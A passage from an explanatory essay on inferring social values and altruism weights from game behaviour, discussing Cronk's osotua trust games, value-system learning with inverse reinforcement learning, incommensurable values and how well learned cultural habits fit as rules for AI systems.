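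In half of the games, the instructions included one more sentence: "This is an osotua game." *Osotua* literally means "umbilical cord" and refers to a lasting relationship in which partners help each other when asked. The ten men Cronk interviewed beforehand agreed closely on its rules. A partner asks only out of genuine need, and only for as much as he needs. The other gives freely if he can. The gifts don't have to balance, and it is wrong to speak of paying for them.

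Across both roles, the extra sentence reduced giving from 35.3% of players' money in the ordinary games to 28.2% in the *osotua* games. The first players also expected less back, 64 shillings instead of about 90. Suppose an observer fits an altruism weight to the second players' decisions, treating each shilling as a separate softmax choice with a precision of 1. The second players returned 32.5% in the ordinary games, which gives a weight of 0.27, and 25.5% in the *osotua* games, which gives −0.07. The observer would conclude that mentioning *osotua*, one of the most important forms of generosity in Maasai life, had made the men slightly spiteful.

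Cronk warns against reading the lower figures as a loss of trust. In the ordinary games, first players who gave more expected more in return, as people do with an investment. In the *osotua* games that link was weaker and not statistically significant, and second players returned more to those who had given less. Cronk suggests that the men were giving only what the other person needed. A single weight on the other player's money can't represent this, because the value of a shilling to the recipient depends on whether he needs it.

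The averages are fairly weak evidence on their own. Cronk used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in one direction, and the overall difference would only just be significant with the usual two-tailed test. The men were also not formally randomised. Each day, the first 25 to arrive played without the extra sentence and the next 25 with it. The change in how returns related to gifts is more informative than the drop in giving, although it also comes from only 25 games per condition.

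Participants sometimes supply the frame themselves. Cronk describes work by Ensminger among the Orma, another Kenyan people, who spontaneously compared a public goods game to *harambee*, the local practice of raising money for shared projects. Two groups with different customs could therefore interpret the same kitchen differently. If one group saw the counter as a place for sharing food and the other saw two competing restaurants, they could behave differently there but treat a hungry neighbour the same way.

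### Agreeing on meanings first

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to settle what each value means before estimating how much anyone cares about it. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the work into two steps. In the first, a program receives comparisons of traces on one value at a time, such as how much more sustainable one route is than another. It fits a reward function $R_v$ for each value $v$. In the second, the program observes what a particular agent $j$ does and uses maximum-entropy IRL to find only the weights:

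$$R_j(s,a) = \sum_v w_{j,v}\, R_v(s,a)$$

In their example, a driver chooses between a short route through a city and a longer one on a highway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability gets −5.6 from the city route and −5.4 from the highway, and so takes the highway even though it is less efficient. Like $\lambda$, these weights depend on the units of the scores. If we halve the sustainability scores and keep the same weights, the totals become −4.6 and −4.8, and the driver takes the city route.

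For the onion game, judges could compare recorded traces by how much they help the neighbour. The program would then estimate the weight each player gives to helping and to scoring. The weights for two groups would be on the same scale, which would avoid comparing two neural networks whose outputs have different zero points and units.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents. In a firefighting task with 1,200 states, the agents weighed professional practice against saving lives whatever the consequences. For an agent with true weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the method estimated 0.401 and 0.601. On a map of Shanghai's roads, the learned policies matched the agents' choices exactly, but some of the weights were wrong. One agent's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the method estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Roads that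 save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights produce the same routes.

Kindness and fairness would be just as hard to separate in the original kitchen, where helping the neighbour usually also makes the scores more equal. Agreeing on what the values mean leaves only a few numbers to learn, but the behaviour still has to include cases where the values conflict. The method also needs many comparisons. For each value, the simulations used 10,000 pairs of traces in the firefighting task and 7,000 on the road map, with an exact figure for how much better one trace in each pair was than the other. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that people could instead rate traces on a simple scale, and these ratings would be easier to collect but less precise.

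A larger difficulty is that people have to agree on what the values mean. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this agreement as necessary for comparing people's weights. But fairness can mean balanced give-and-take to one person and an equal share of the work to another. If judges defined generosity as the amount given, they would rate Cronk's *osotua* players as less generous, although those players may have followed a stricter idea of generosity than the judges'. With the two-step method, researchers can at least ask both groups to judge and check whether they agree.

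*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to populations, using real data on train travel. The method learns one shared meaning for each value and several sets of weights, and assigns each person to one of the sets. It favours sets that predict their members' stated choices well and make different predictions from one another. Researchers could use it to group the kitchen players by behaviour first, then check whether Latino and White players fall into different groups. Since ethnicity accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing, many Latino and White players would probably fall into the same groups.

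### Values that people won't trade

All these methods assume that people add up their values, so that enough of one can make up for a loss in another. Some values don't seem to work like this. Suppose a cook would never steal from the neighbour's pot, however many points stealing earned. With any finite weight on honesty, a model would wrongly predict that the cook steals once the prize is large enough.

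A person's options can also be neither equally good nor better or worse than each other, as when someone has to choose between helping a friend and keeping a promise. If a cook passes half of their onions, the two options have equal value under a softmax model. At a precision of 2, one extra point for keeping the onion should then reduce passing to 12%. A cook who is torn between two obligations might still pass half. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can be incomplete for this reason, although they use weighted sums to keep their models simple.

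In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that utility functions neglect values that people can't measure on a common scale. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on.

These objections are weaker when a reward function only describes behaviour in a small game. A player with 60 seconds and two places to put an onion has to make a trade-off, and a number can summarise it. The objections are much stronger against using that number outside the game, where the options may include some that the same player would refuse to consider.

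### From a group's habits to a machine's rules

Even a perfect description of how a group treats others would not settle how a machine should treat them. Oliveira and colleagues argue that AI systems should learn from the community they work in, as a child does, because cultures differ in what they find acceptable. But they also cite research showing that children pick up racial biases by watching adults.

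Suppose players pass 30% of their onions to neighbours from their own ethnic group and 10% to everyone else. With a precision of 2 and equal costs and benefits, their altruism weights are 0.58 for their own group and −0.10 for others. A researcher who fits a single weight will miss the difference. Adding the neighbour's ethnicity to the inputs makes the model more accurate, but a machine that acts on it will behave worse, because it will reproduce the players' discrimination more closely.

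The filters that Oliveira and colleagues propose would block behaviour that is discriminatory, illegal or contrary to the principles of the surrounding society. But they may miss legal habits that the group's own members regret. Sen's rankings of rankings would be useful here, because a community could use them to tell the developers which of its habits it would like a machine to copy.

A player's generosity in the kitchen game is poor evidence of how altruistic they want a machine to be, even if it accurately reflects how altruistic they are. A player who passes an onion gives up their own points, but a machine that makes a donation will usually be giving away someone else's money. People who are generous with their own money may want an assistant to be careful with it, and may prefer to make the gifts themselves.

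An accurate description can also help people with bad intentions. Oliveira and colleagues warn that someone could win the trust of many people at once by using agents that imitate each person's cultural identity.

### Tests that could fail

To show that a difference between learned rewards is a difference in social values, researchers need tests that the other explanations would probably fail.

| Other explanation | Test | Result that would support different values |
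|---|---|---|
| Different expectations | Show players beforehand what the neighbour does with onions | The gap remains when everyone expects the same |
| Different understanding | Add a round beside a program that players know gains nothing | The groups pass equally often to the program and differ only with people |
| Different make-up | Compare players of the same gender, politics and recruitment site | The gap remains within these categories |
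| Different customs for the game | Describe the same payoffs in several ways | The groups keep their order under each description |
| Enjoyment of the act of giving | Change how much the neighbour gains and what helping costs | The groups differ in how strongly they respond to the neighbour's gain |
| A habit specific to one game | Use the learned reward to predict the same people's choices in another game | It predicts better than each person's sharing rate does |

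The second test follows experiments on confusion in public goods games, in which many people also gave money to computers. The last test is the most demanding, and nobody has yet run the donation test on people. It needs a good comparison, because someone who shares a lot in one game may well do so in the next, and a researcher can predict that without a reward function. The learned reward has to predict something more, such as the price at which a person stops giving.

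Two groups are also too few, because a guess about which group will give more would be right half the time. With five groups, the chance of guessing the full order is 1 in 120. More groups would also make it less likely that an accidental difference, such as the proportion of men, matches the predicted order.

Researchers could begin the test for group make-up without recruiting anyone, because Oliveira and colleagues have published their data. The sample has 57 Latino and 148 White women, and 53 Latino and 42 White men. If the gap of 0.10 onions per soup holds within each gender, and sharing varies as much within each gender as in the whole group, the gap would be about 2.4 standard errors for women and 2.0 for men, which is just enough for a useful first check.
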